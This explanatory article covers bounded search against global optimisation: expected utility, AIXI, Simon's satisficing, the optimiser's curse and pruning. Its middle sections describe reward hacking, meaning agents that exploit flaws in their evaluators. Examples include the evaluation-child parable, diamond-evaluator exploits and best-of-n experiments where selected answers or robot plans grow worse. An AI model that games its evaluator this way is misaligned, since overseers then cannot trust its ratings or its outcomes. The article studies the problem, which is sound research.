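# Bounded search as an alternative to global optimisation: choosing which plans to consider and how long to deliberate

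## What does it mean to search for the best of all plans?

In bounded search, an agent examines only some of its possible plans, for a limited time, and acts on what it has found. Global optimisation instead requires the agent to rate every possible plan and carry out the one with the highest rating. This is the model of rational choice behind much of economics, decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence. No person, firm or computer program can do it except in small or specially structured problems.

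Here, a plan is any sequence of actions an agent could carry out, or any policy, meaning a set of instructions of the form "if this happens, do that". The plan space is the set of all such plans, including those the agent has never thought of. The evaluator is the procedure the agent uses to rate a plan. It may be a calculation, a simulation or a hunch, and its ratings can be wrong.

### The rule of highest expected utility

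Expected utility theory is the standard account of what makes one plan better than another when outcomes are uncertain. It assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how much the agent prefers it. A plan's expected utility is the average of these utilities, weighted by how likely the plan is to lead to each outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella leaves her dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which is worth 5. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so she should take the umbrella.

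Written for plans, the rule is

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \sum_{o \in O} P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan, $\Pi$ is the space of all plans, and $O$ is the set of possible outcomes. $P(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent carries out $\pi$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The symbol $\sum$ means that the products of probability and utility are added up over all outcomes. "Arg max" means the plan with the highest total, which is called $\pi^{*}$.

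The set $\Pi$ under the "arg max" has only two options in the umbrella problem, so nobody has to search. Once the options are whole plans, searching $\Pi$ becomes the main difficulty. Treating options as whole plans is a simplification. Joyce (2005), in *Decision Theory*, notes that early theorists hoped to reduce any series of decisions to one choice among contingency plans, and that few still hold this view. The simplification is still good enough to show how large the search would be.

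### A standard and a procedure

The formula can be read as a standard or as a procedure. On the first reading, a choice is right when no other plan in $\Pi$ has a higher expected utility, however the agent came to make it. On the second, the agent must generate every plan, rate each one, and keep the best. Joyce is explicit that expected utility theory offers only the standard. Rational agents choose as if they maximised expected utility, but they need not even have the concept of it.

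Acting on the best plan is a standard, while comparing every plan is a procedure, and an agent can satisfy either without the other. Suppose a courier drives the best possible route because her predecessor left it taped to the dashboard. She meets the standard without having compared any routes. Her colleague might use a computer to compare every possible route, but choose a bad one because the map has a wrong distance in it. He has followed the procedure, but his computer maximised the evaluator's rating, which is only an estimate of expected utility.

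The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* draws a parallel with arithmetic. Peano's axioms determine which sums are correct, but they are not advice on how to teach a child to add. Good advice would have to take account of what children can do.

This separation makes the theory easier to defend but does not remove every difficulty. The standard still compares the chosen plan with every other plan in $\Pi$, including plans that would take centuries to find, and one can fairly ask whether a standard that no agent could reliably meet is the right one. Philosophers have had the same dispute about belief. No human could check all their beliefs for consistency, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some epistemologists therefore reject complete consistency as a norm.

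### The courier's stops

Suppose the courier has 12 parcels and can visit the addresses in any order. A plan is an order of stops, and her evaluator adds up the driving times from a map. She has 12 choices for the first stop, 11 for the second, and so on down to 1, which makes 479,001,600 possible orders. A computer that rates a million orders a second can rate them all in about 8 minutes, so global optimisation is practical for 12 parcels, but it becomes impractical with only a few more.

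| Stops | Possible orders | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 479,001,600 | about 8 minutes |
| 15 | about 1.3 × 10¹² | about 15 days |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 77,000 years |

Faster hardware helps less than one would hope. A computer a thousand times faster lets a planner add only two stops to a round of 20 without waiting longer.

Good route-planning software doesn't list every order. If the driving time between two addresses never changes, the best way to finish the round depends only on where the driver is and which stops remain. A program can work out the best finish from each such position once and reuse it. Planning 20 stops then takes about 100 million additions, or under two minutes at the same speed. So an agent can sometimes find the best plan in a space far too large to list. But the method relies on a structure in the evaluator that weakens once traffic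 varies by the hour and customers mind late deliveries. Even with that structure intact, 40 stops would take more than 13 years.

Policies are harder to search exhaustively than fixed orders because there are far more of them. Suppose the courier learns one yes-or-no fact after each delivery, such as whether the ring road is clear, and can choose her next stop accordingly. Six stops allow only 720 fixed orders but about 16.5 trillion policies. Rating those policies one by one at a million a second would take 191 days.

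The best fixed order follows from what she already knows, since the map gives every driving time, but she hasn't worked it out. Most formal models of decision avoid this problem by assuming that an agent knows everything that follows from her beliefs, which is called logical omniscience. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on bounded rationality, objected with the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

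### AIXI, an agent that considers everything

Theorists have nonetheless described an agent with no such limits, to see what perfect choice would look like. The best-known description is AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter builds it from a theory of learning and a theory of planning. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate, and it gives more complex ones much less weight at the start. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that fit them.

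*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes how AIXI then selects the action sequences it expects to yield the most reward up to some horizon, typically twice the time elapsed so far. It considers every possible future within that horizon. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead means 10²⁰ futures, and AIXI would weigh each of them under infinitely many hypotheses.

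AIXI is optimal in one sense. One proposed measure of intelligence is the total reward that an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI is by definition the upper bound on that measure, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, and neither the agent nor the measure is computable. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, called AIXI's incomputability its major drawback. The courier's search would end after 77,000 years, but no program on any machine can compute AIXI's choices in general.

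Planning adds to the difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's weighted mixture of environments is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach its probabilities from below without ever knowing how close it has come. AIXI itself lacks even this property. A maximiser has to determine which of two plans is better, and it can't do so from two estimates that may both still rise. People have run only approximations of AIXI. Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

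Limited computing power is only one of the differences between a real agent and AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He can hold the entire game in his head and treat it as a function from button presses to results. AIXI is an agent of this type. Emmy acts in the real world and is part of what she is trying to predict.

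Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store one fully accurate model of it, let alone every possible model. She also has no function to maximise, because her choice is itself part of the world. Only one action will ever happen, and it is unclear what she compares it with. The survey shows how this can lead to a bad choice, using a program that chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill by searching for proofs about its own behaviour. Under one natural design, a long enough search leads it to prove that taking the ten would yield nothing. It therefore takes the five, and because it never takes the ten, the conditional it proved is technically true.

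AIXI would face a version of Emmy's predicament if anyone could build it. It considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world with AIXI in it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is one attempt to define an embedded counterpart. For bounded search, the important difference between Emmy and Alexei is that her thinking happens in the world and uses up time there. Alexei may gather information about which game he is in, but he never has to manage his own thinking.

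### Simon's objection

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued against global optimisation as a model of human choice decades before AIXI. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) wrote that the classical model requires a chooser to attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know what each option will lead to, or at least the probabilities. He found a "complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in situations of any complexity. Real choosers don't begin with a list of options, they know the consequences only roughly, and they run out of time. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to a field study in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Two officials ran the city's playgrounds together and agreed on the aims, but they argued constantly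 over how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervision. According to Simon's textbooks, they should have balanced the marginal return of one against the other, but they couldn't because nobody had any measure of what an extra dollar of either would achieve.

Simon distinguished the set of all alternatives from the subset that the chooser considers, and observed that one can maximise over either. Replacing $\Pi$ in the formula with a smaller set $C$ of considered plans makes the arithmetic manageable, but the result then depends on how plans get into $C$. Simon tried this out on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for lines that led to clearly won positions, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. He offered the figure as a rough estimate, and two positions analysed by one man are thin evidence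 about chess, but they do show how much searching a good choice of $C$ might avoid.

Besides shrinking the set of plans, a planner can simplify the model of the world until its optimum is easy to compute, as Simon describes in his lecture. He and his colleagues did this for factories planning production under uncertain demand. They assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best decision rule a simple linear one. That rule is optimal for the simplified factory but at best satisfactory for the real one. A planner can instead keep a more realistic model and give up the optimum, taking an option once it meets a set standard, which Simon called satisficing. He thought neither approach was better in general.

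### What a bounded searcher has to decide

Suppose the courier has 20 stops and ten minutes before she must leave. In that time her computer can rate 600 million orderings of the stops, about one in four billion of the possible ones. She has to choose which orderings it rates, since a random sample would mostly consist of routes that zigzag across town. She also has to decide how long to search, because the ten minutes are partly her own choice and each extra minute delays every parcel. During the search, she has to decide whether to improve the best ordering so far, try one of a different shape, or check a driving time that looks suspicious.

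She has two separate reasons not to search every plan. One is that thinking takes time and energy, and past some point a slightly shorter route is not worth the wait. This would be true even if her map were perfect. It is also the easier reason to fit into the classical theory. One way is to count the thinking time against the value of the route. Another, called bounded optimality, is to judge the program she runs instead of each choice it produces.

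The other reason is error, which would remain even if computation took no time. Suppose the map gives one minute for a drive between two of her stops that really takes thirty. Only one in ten of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders includes that drive, but a search through all of them will very probably end on one that does, because the mistake takes 29 minutes off the estimated time of every such order and the search selects the lowest time. This is a simple case of what decision analysts call the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the top-rated option to be overrated. A faster computer would weaken the argument about computing time, but it would not correct the map, and it would make her more likely to find the orders that the map gets wrong.

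## Can considering more plans make the choice worse?

The courier's faulty map is a case where a wider search leads to a worse route, but there is a simple argument that this should never happen. Suppose a colleague suggests one more route to her, and looking at it takes no time. She takes it if it is better than her current favourite and ignores it otherwise. By this argument, an extra option can't make her choice worse, and the same is true of each further option until she has considered every plan.

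The argument would be sound if she could see how good each route really is. But she has only the evaluator's ratings, so the argument also requires that the top-rated plan be worth, on average, as much as its rating. If it is, the expected value of her choice equals the highest rating she has found, which can't fall when she adds a plan to the set. An evaluator can be accurate on average over all plans and still fail this condition, because the top-rated plans are not a representative sample.

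### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that an agent who picks the plan with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose each estimate is the plan's true value plus an error that averages zero, and call the truly best plan B. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as B's, so on average it is at least B's true value. Since no plan is worth more than B, the chosen plan's estimate is on average at least as high as its own true value, and strictly higher if errors sometimes lift another plan's estimate above B's.

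The average gap between the top rating and that plan's true value is largest when the plans are equally good, which is also when the choice between them makes no difference. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three plans whose ratings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the plans are equally good, the top rating is on average 0.85 too high. When their true values are one unit apart, the gap is 0.54, and the agent picks the best plan 73% of the time. When they are three units apart, the gap is 0.07, and the agent picks the best plan 98% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

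Suppose that plans' true values also vary, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each plan's rating is its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. Half of the variance in ratings then comes from real differences between plans and half from error, so plans with a given rating are worth half that rating on average.

| Plans rated | Average rating of the top plan | Its average true value |
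|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

An agent that rates 1,000 plans instead of 10 overestimates its chosen plan by 2.29 instead of 1.09, but that plan is also worth more than twice as much. In this model, the optimiser's curse makes the agent overconfident about its choice, but a wider search still leads to a better plan. The curse alone is therefore no reason to stop searching, at least when thinking uses no time or other resources.

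### Correcting the ratings

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each rating with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The agent starts with a prior, meaning a view of how good plans tend to be before it has rated any, and moves every rating back towards it. When values and errors are both normal, the corrected estimate is

$$E[V \mid r] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,(r - \mu)$$

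where $r$ is the rating, $V$ the true value and $\mu$ the average value of a plan. $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of true values and $\sigma_X^2$ the variance of the errors. The fraction is one half in the example above, so the agent that found a plan rated 3.55 would expect 1.77 from it, and would be right on average. The corrected ratings satisfy the condition that the free-option argument needs.

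If all errors are equally large, the correction lowers the agent's expectations but doesn't change the ranking. It can change the choice when the agent knows some plans less well than others. Suppose a novel route has a rating of 3 with an error variance of 3, and a familiar one has a rating of 2 with an error variance of one third. The formula multiplies the first rating by a quarter and the second by three quarters, so the familiar route ranks higher, with a corrected rating of 1.5 compared with 0.75.

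All this depends on the agent having the prior and the error variances right. If it has them wrong, considering more plans can lead to a worse choice even after the correction. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is unusually hard to judge, so that its error has a standard deviation of 10, but the agent believes that all errors have a standard deviation of 1. Among 100,000 plans, about 100 will be of the hard kind, and the best-rated of these will be rated around 25. The agent halves this rating and expects the plan to be worth about 12.6, but it is really worth about 0.25, because nearly all of its rating is error. If the agent had considered only 100 plans, it would usually have met none of the hard kind, and its choice would have been worth about 1.7.

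### Rare plans that fool the evaluator

The damage is greater if the misjudged plans are disastrous rather than mediocre. Suppose one plan in 10,000 always gets the top rating, but carrying it out loses 100 units of value, on the scale where ordinary plans have a standard deviation of 1. All other plans behave as in the earlier table.

| Plans rated | Value of the choice if no plan fools the evaluator | Chance of meeting one that does | Expected value overall |
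|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 0.3% | 1.14 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | −7.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63% | −62 |

The agent does best if it considers about 30 plans. Each tenfold increase in plans adds less benefit than the one before, while the risk of disaster at first grows in proportion to the number of plans. If a disaster meant a loss of only 10, the best number would be about 200. If there were no disastrous plans, considering more plans would always help. The case for a narrow search therefore depends on how common disastrous plans are and how bad they are. An agent that could estimate either of these well might also be able to repair its evaluator.

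### Heavy-tailed errors

Plans can also mislead an evaluator to different degrees. In a normal distribution, extreme values become rarer so quickly that fewer than 1% of the values more than 4 standard deviations above average are also more than 5 above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as $x$ grows. If it falls as $1/x^3$, for example, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5.

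Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what this does to selection. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once people make it a target.) In one of their models, a plan's rating is its true value $V$ plus an independent error $X$, and the agent picks at random among the plans rated above a threshold $t$. Raising $t$ has roughly the effect of examining more plans and taking the best. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of $V$, then

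$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid V + X \ge t] = E[V]$$

As the number of plans considered grows without limit, the selected plan ends up worth no more, on average, than one picked at random. If the tail of the error is lighter than any exponential, as it is for normal errors, and there is no upper limit to how good a plan can be, the selected plan's expected value instead grows without bound.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the same problem, explains the difference by considering the most likely way for a plan to get a very high rating. If values and errors are normally distributed with equal spread, the rating most likely comes from a mixture of high value and high error, because an extreme in either one is very improbable. If both have heavy tails, it most likely comes from one extreme, in either the value or the error. If only the error has a heavy tail, that extreme is almost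 always an error. The expected value of the chosen plan then typically rises under mild selection and sinks back as selection gets stronger.

In this model, as long as error and value are independent, the selected plan is never worse on average than a random one, though heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of searching. The selected plan can be worse than random only if the error depends on how good the plan is, and this can happen even when the evaluator is unbiased at every level of true value. The guarantee for light-tailed errors also fails without independence. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the evaluator rates very good and very bad plans perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on plans with true values between −1 and 1. A very high rating then almost always belongs to one of these mediocre plans, because an extreme error is more likely than an extreme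 true value.

Independence is the model's weakest assumption, as the essay acknowledges. A reviewer objected that a measure usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar situations. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. An expert's opinion of a proposal is normally informative, but not if the proposal contains extremely clever manipulation. The reviewer saw no reason to expect such effects to behave like independent noise.

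### Plans that exploit the evaluator

In 2022 two alignment researchers made an argument of this kind against a class of AI designs in which an agent looks for the plan that an evaluator rates highest. The evaluator may be a model of human judgement or a fixed utility function. AIXI, which considers every possible future, is the extreme case. The researchers argued that such an agent actively searches for the evaluator's mistakes, because a plan that exploits a flaw in the evaluator, which computer scientists call an adversarial input, can get a higher rating than any plan that doesn't.

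They illustrated the argument with a parable. A mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She can raise him to be "evaluation-child", who wants to do whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour, or "value-child", who wants to work hard and behave well. At first nobody can tell them apart. But evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and he begins to pick up on her quirks. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so his model gives slightly higher ratings to plans that put him near the gym teacher, and he works a little less to be there. When he becomes far more intelligent, he studies the model itself. He might find that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes it return a rating of ten million, where good behaviour gets an 8 or a 9. Value-child has no reason to look for such a plan, because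 scribbling on a blackboard isn't working hard.

To show that the problem is not limited to mothers, the researchers looked for weaknesses in several possible evaluators for the simple goal of making diamonds.

| Evaluator | A plan that could exploit it |
|---|---|
| People with enhanced abilities study the plan for 5,000 years and write down how many diamonds it will produce | Actions that impair these people's minds, so that they stop early and write down a huge number |
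| A model predicts the world 100 years ahead, and a formula counts the diamonds in it | Making diamonds that exist only around the time of the count, or finding a plan about which the model or the formula is badly wrong |
| The agent has a human-like concept of a diamond and rates a plan by how strongly the predicted result activates it | Making objects that activate the concept more strongly than diamonds do |

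The researchers also thought that the Bayesian correction would not help, because a search over a very wide space would find the flaws in the prior too. The earlier example illustrates this, since the ratings of the hard-to-judge plans stayed far too high after the agent had halved them.

A correspondent objected that the argument is too broad. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to every other plan. An agent that maximises this rating over all plans does what the designer wanted. One of the two researchers accepted the objection, agreeing that there is nothing to exploit if designers whitelist a few plans in advance. His narrower claim was that nobody knows how to build a maximiser that acts in the real world, finds a plan its designers could not have specified, and does what they wanted.

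The narrower claim is more plausible, but it rests on an unproven judgement about evaluators. The same researcher granted that safe evaluators may exist in principle, but was about 95% confident that nobody would train a secure one. Some evaluators are much harder to fool than others. A program that checks formal proofs can accept a proof that no human could have written, with no worry that the proof is persuasive nonsense. Plans that involve people, markets or physical objects have no such checker.

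Value-child can also choose a bad plan because of an error. He could read some popular neuroscience, overestimate what surgery can do for his concentration, and ask a friend to operate on him. The researchers replied that he would make such a mistake by accident, whereas evaluation-child looks for mistakes on purpose. They also claimed that an agent able to predict its own errors would try to avoid such plans. But value-child's safety depends on how he searches as much as on what he wants. He has to compare plans somehow, and if he compared all possible plans and took the one that seemed to involve the most hard work, he would be selecting for errors too.

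*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises the worry. It considers an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy that maximises a proxy for its designer's preferences. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about those preferences. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because a robot that moves at random falls over. An agent with the right degree of limited capability does better than both the maximising agent and random behaviour.

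The theorem depends heavily on its conditions. Marklund and colleagues have in mind a world in which almost all possible outcomes are close to worthless and the present state is much better than that. In such a world, an agent that is very good at reaching outcomes unrelated to the designer's wishes destroys most of what the designer has. Someone who thinks that typical mistakes in an objective lead to slightly worse versions of the intended outcome will not accept this premise, and the theorem is not evidence for it.

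### Experiments with best-of-n sampling

Experimenters can measure this effect in language models because they can set the exact number of candidate answers. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Developers typically train the reward model on comparisons, so that it predicts which of two answers people would prefer. According to a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a larger n makes it easier to find both strong answers and answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

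As selection gets stronger, the true quality of the chosen answer could in principle keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes these four patterns and uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point in the third where quality starts to fall.

The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they selected answers by the proxy's score and checked them against the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell, and for best-of-n it followed the curve

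$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows so slowly with n, it takes far more answers to eliminate the gain than to reach the peak. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, the gain would not disappear until about 50 billion, assuming the formula still held. Sampling a few times too many answers therefore reduces the gain only slightly in this setting. The model's ordinary output also limits what the search can find here, unlike in a search through all possible text.

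Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, since they would make the gold score rise steadily with the proxy score, as in the first table. Heavy tails could explain it, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in the open reward models they tested. When one of these models scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, the scores were approximately normal. The tests didn't cover all possible answers, though, and far rarer ones might reveal heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that error and quality are related, with the features that earn an undeserved score also tending to make an answer worse.

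Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer and larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion, and n goes up to 8,192. The best achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. This form fitted the results for the smallest proxy with an $R^2$ of 0.992, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Their theory gives an upper limit of the same form. If every comparison is relevant to the prompt, 500 times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 37%. More data allows a wider search, but even a small improvement in the final choice requires much more data.

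Gold models are only stand-ins for the truth, so tasks with checkable answers make a useful comparison. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With several language models, accuracy rose at first as n grew and then declined, while the reward model's score kept rising. They also proved that best-of-n must eventually get worse in some problems where the reward model is accurate on average, because errors on rare answers barely affect the average but can determine which answer scores highest. Their alternative method allows for this uncertainty by not pursuing higher scores beyond a certain point, and its accuracy didn't decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K, and a different correction with which accuracy kept improving as n grew. So the decline comes from relying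 on the top score without allowing for error, and a system that gives less weight to high scores on unusual answers can benefit from a wider search.

The experiment closest to planning in the ordinary sense is in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where a robot controller proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and the system carried out the one with the best combined score for progress and safety. The researchers then introduced errors into the simulator, for example by making the simulated arm respond too strongly to commands, and ran 60 household-style tasks in a separate, unaltered simulation.

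Across all tasks, a wider search helped even with the faulty simulators. When the number of candidates rose from 1 to 75, the share of tasks that the robot completed safely rose from 43.8% to 47.0%. With a perfect simulator it reached 49.8%, so the errors removed about half of the benefit. In some tasks, the errors made a wider search do worse than a narrower one. Safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75 in one group of tasks that tested safety around people, and from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75 in a soda-can handover task. The researchers picked these cases because they showed the effect, and the samples were small, with 50 runs per setting in the first case and 10 in the second.

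A further test held the situations fixed and varied only how many of the saved candidates the system could choose from. The system first discarded every sequence that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then took the one with the best progress score. It chose an unsafe sequence 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. The simulator had predicted no violation in all of these cases, so checking its predictions more strictly would not have prevented these choices.

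## How can an agent limit which plans it considers?

An agent can remove plans from its search, which computer scientists call pruning. Pruning is lossless if the best plan is certain to remain, as when the agent has proved that none of the removed plans beats a plan it already has. Pruning without such a guarantee is lossy, and usually takes much less work but may remove the best plan.

### Pruning that loses nothing

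The courier's route-planning software uses dynamic programming to discard routes without losing the best one. It works out the best finish from each position only once. Suppose two partial routes cover the same eight addresses and end at the same door, one after 90 minutes and the other after 100. The best finish is the same for both, so the program drops the slower start and all 479,001,600 routes that begin with it. MathWorld's *Held-Karp Algorithm* gives the method's running time for $n$ stops as on the order of $n^2 2^n$ steps, so adding one stop to a long round slightly more than doubles the work.

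Another lossless method, branch and bound, discards whole groups of plans by working out the best that any member could achieve. Suppose the courier already has a complete route of 180 minutes, and the program turns to the routes that begin with the airport and then the harbour. Those two drives take 75 minutes. No drive to any of the 18 remaining stops is shorter than 6 minutes, so the rest of the round must take at least 108 minutes. Every route in the group therefore takes at least 183 minutes, and the program can discard all 6.4 × 10¹⁵ of them after one small calculation.

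With refined versions of this method, researchers have found the best route through tens of thousands of stops. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* lists several such results, including a tour of 49,687 British pubs. The number of possible orders for the pubs has more than 200,000 digits, but the search divided the problem into only 557,271 subproblems. This still took the equivalent of 250 years on a single processor core. In 2025 researchers at Roskilde and Waterloo found the best route through 81,998 bars in South Korea, which the University of Waterloo describes as the largest problem of its kind with a proven optimum.

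However, all these proofs concern the ratings that plans receive. The Korean tour, for example, is proven optimal only for a routing program's estimates of walking times. Lossless pruning saves computation but doesn't correct errors in the evaluator. With the courier's faulty map, it will lead her more quickly to the same bad route that an exhaustive search would find.

Lossless pruning also depends on structure that many problems lack. Dynamic programming needs a way to treat different histories as equivalent, and branch and bound needs bounds tight enough to rule out plans. Someone planning a career has neither, so they have to leave out most possible plans without proof that the best one isn't among them.

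### Plans as filters

An agent can limit which plans it considers by relying on what it has already decided to do. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed an agent whose existing plans reduce how much further thinking it must do. They observed that research on AI planning had concentrated on constructing a course of action, while decision theory weighed options that it took as given. A real agent has to do both, and the world may change while it is thinking.

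Suppose the agent has decided to buy a book today. This plan is partial because it doesn't yet specify where to buy the book or how to pay. These gaps give the agent definite problems to work on, and a component called the means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill them. Another component, the opportunity analyser, proposes options when the agent's surroundings change. A compatibility filter checks every proposal against the agent's existing plans. If the agent has planned to spend all its cash at lunch, the filter rejects paying cash for the book but allows paying by card. The agent deliberates only about the options that pass, and its choice becomes part of its plans and constrains its later thinking.

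The filter saves effort only if checking an option takes much less work than deliberating about it. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking only for simple conflicts, such as two actions that overlap in time and place. They also accept filters that are "leaky", letting some incompatible options through, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones.

Even a perfect compatibility filter would sometimes block a good option, because the agent made its plans with limited knowledge. The design therefore includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option that is incompatible with its plans. After considering the option, the agent may still keep its existing plan.

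Bratman and colleagues work through the possible cases using the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a blank screen and brings a new picture tube because she expects the old one to have burned out. At the terminal, she finds something unexpected.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast right down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | A large saving for little thought |
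| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better than replacement | Reconsiders at length, and repairs it | The gain is smaller than the cost of deliberating |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | Wasted deliberation |
| A spare tube of another type, worse than hers | Carries on | Nothing lost |
| A spare tube slightly better than hers, and the comparison would be quick | Carries on | A missed opportunity |
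| A spare tube slightly better than hers, but the comparison would displace important work | Carries on | The right decision, despite the worse tube |

The last case shows how this design differs from the rule of choosing the best available plan. Rosie carries out an option she would have rejected if she had thought about it, but she does better than if she had stopped to think. Bratman and colleagues say that acting this way does not count against a well-designed agent.

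An override that is too sensitive causes more of the wasted deliberation in the second and third rows, while one that isn't sensitive enough causes more missed opportunities. Suppose picture tubes are expensive, and Rosie always reconsiders when she learns of an alternative to replacing one. This policy will often save a tube but sometimes waste her time. A narrower policy would waste less time but miss some savings. No setting avoids both mistakes, but the agent can adjust its thresholds if it notices too many of either.

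### How often to reconsider

The right setting depends on how fast the world changes, which several researchers studied in a simulation called Tileworld. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes an agent on a grid with tiles, holes and obstacles. The agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes, and some holes are worth more than others. New holes appear while it works, so it has to decide whether to abandon the hole it is filling.

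In one version of the agent, deliberation meant estimating the value of each hole $h$ as

$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

where $a$ is the agent's position and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tiles needed to fill the hole. The estimate is roughly the number of points per unit of travel. The override used less information. It allowed a new hole into deliberation only if its score exceeded the current hole's score by more than a threshold $v$, whatever the distances. A high threshold makes the agent stick to its plan, and a low enough one makes it consider every new hole.

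This world was too simple to show much about filtering, because deliberation took so little time that a filter could save almost none. Pollack later acknowledged that the agent had only one type of goal and very little to deliberate about.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld and replaced the override with a fixed rule for when to reconsider. One agent reconsidered at every tick, another after a fixed number of ticks, and a third only after finishing its current task. According to Fabrizio Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the agent that finished each task first did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time reopening decisions, while the agent that reconsidered at every tick did best when the world changed very fast.

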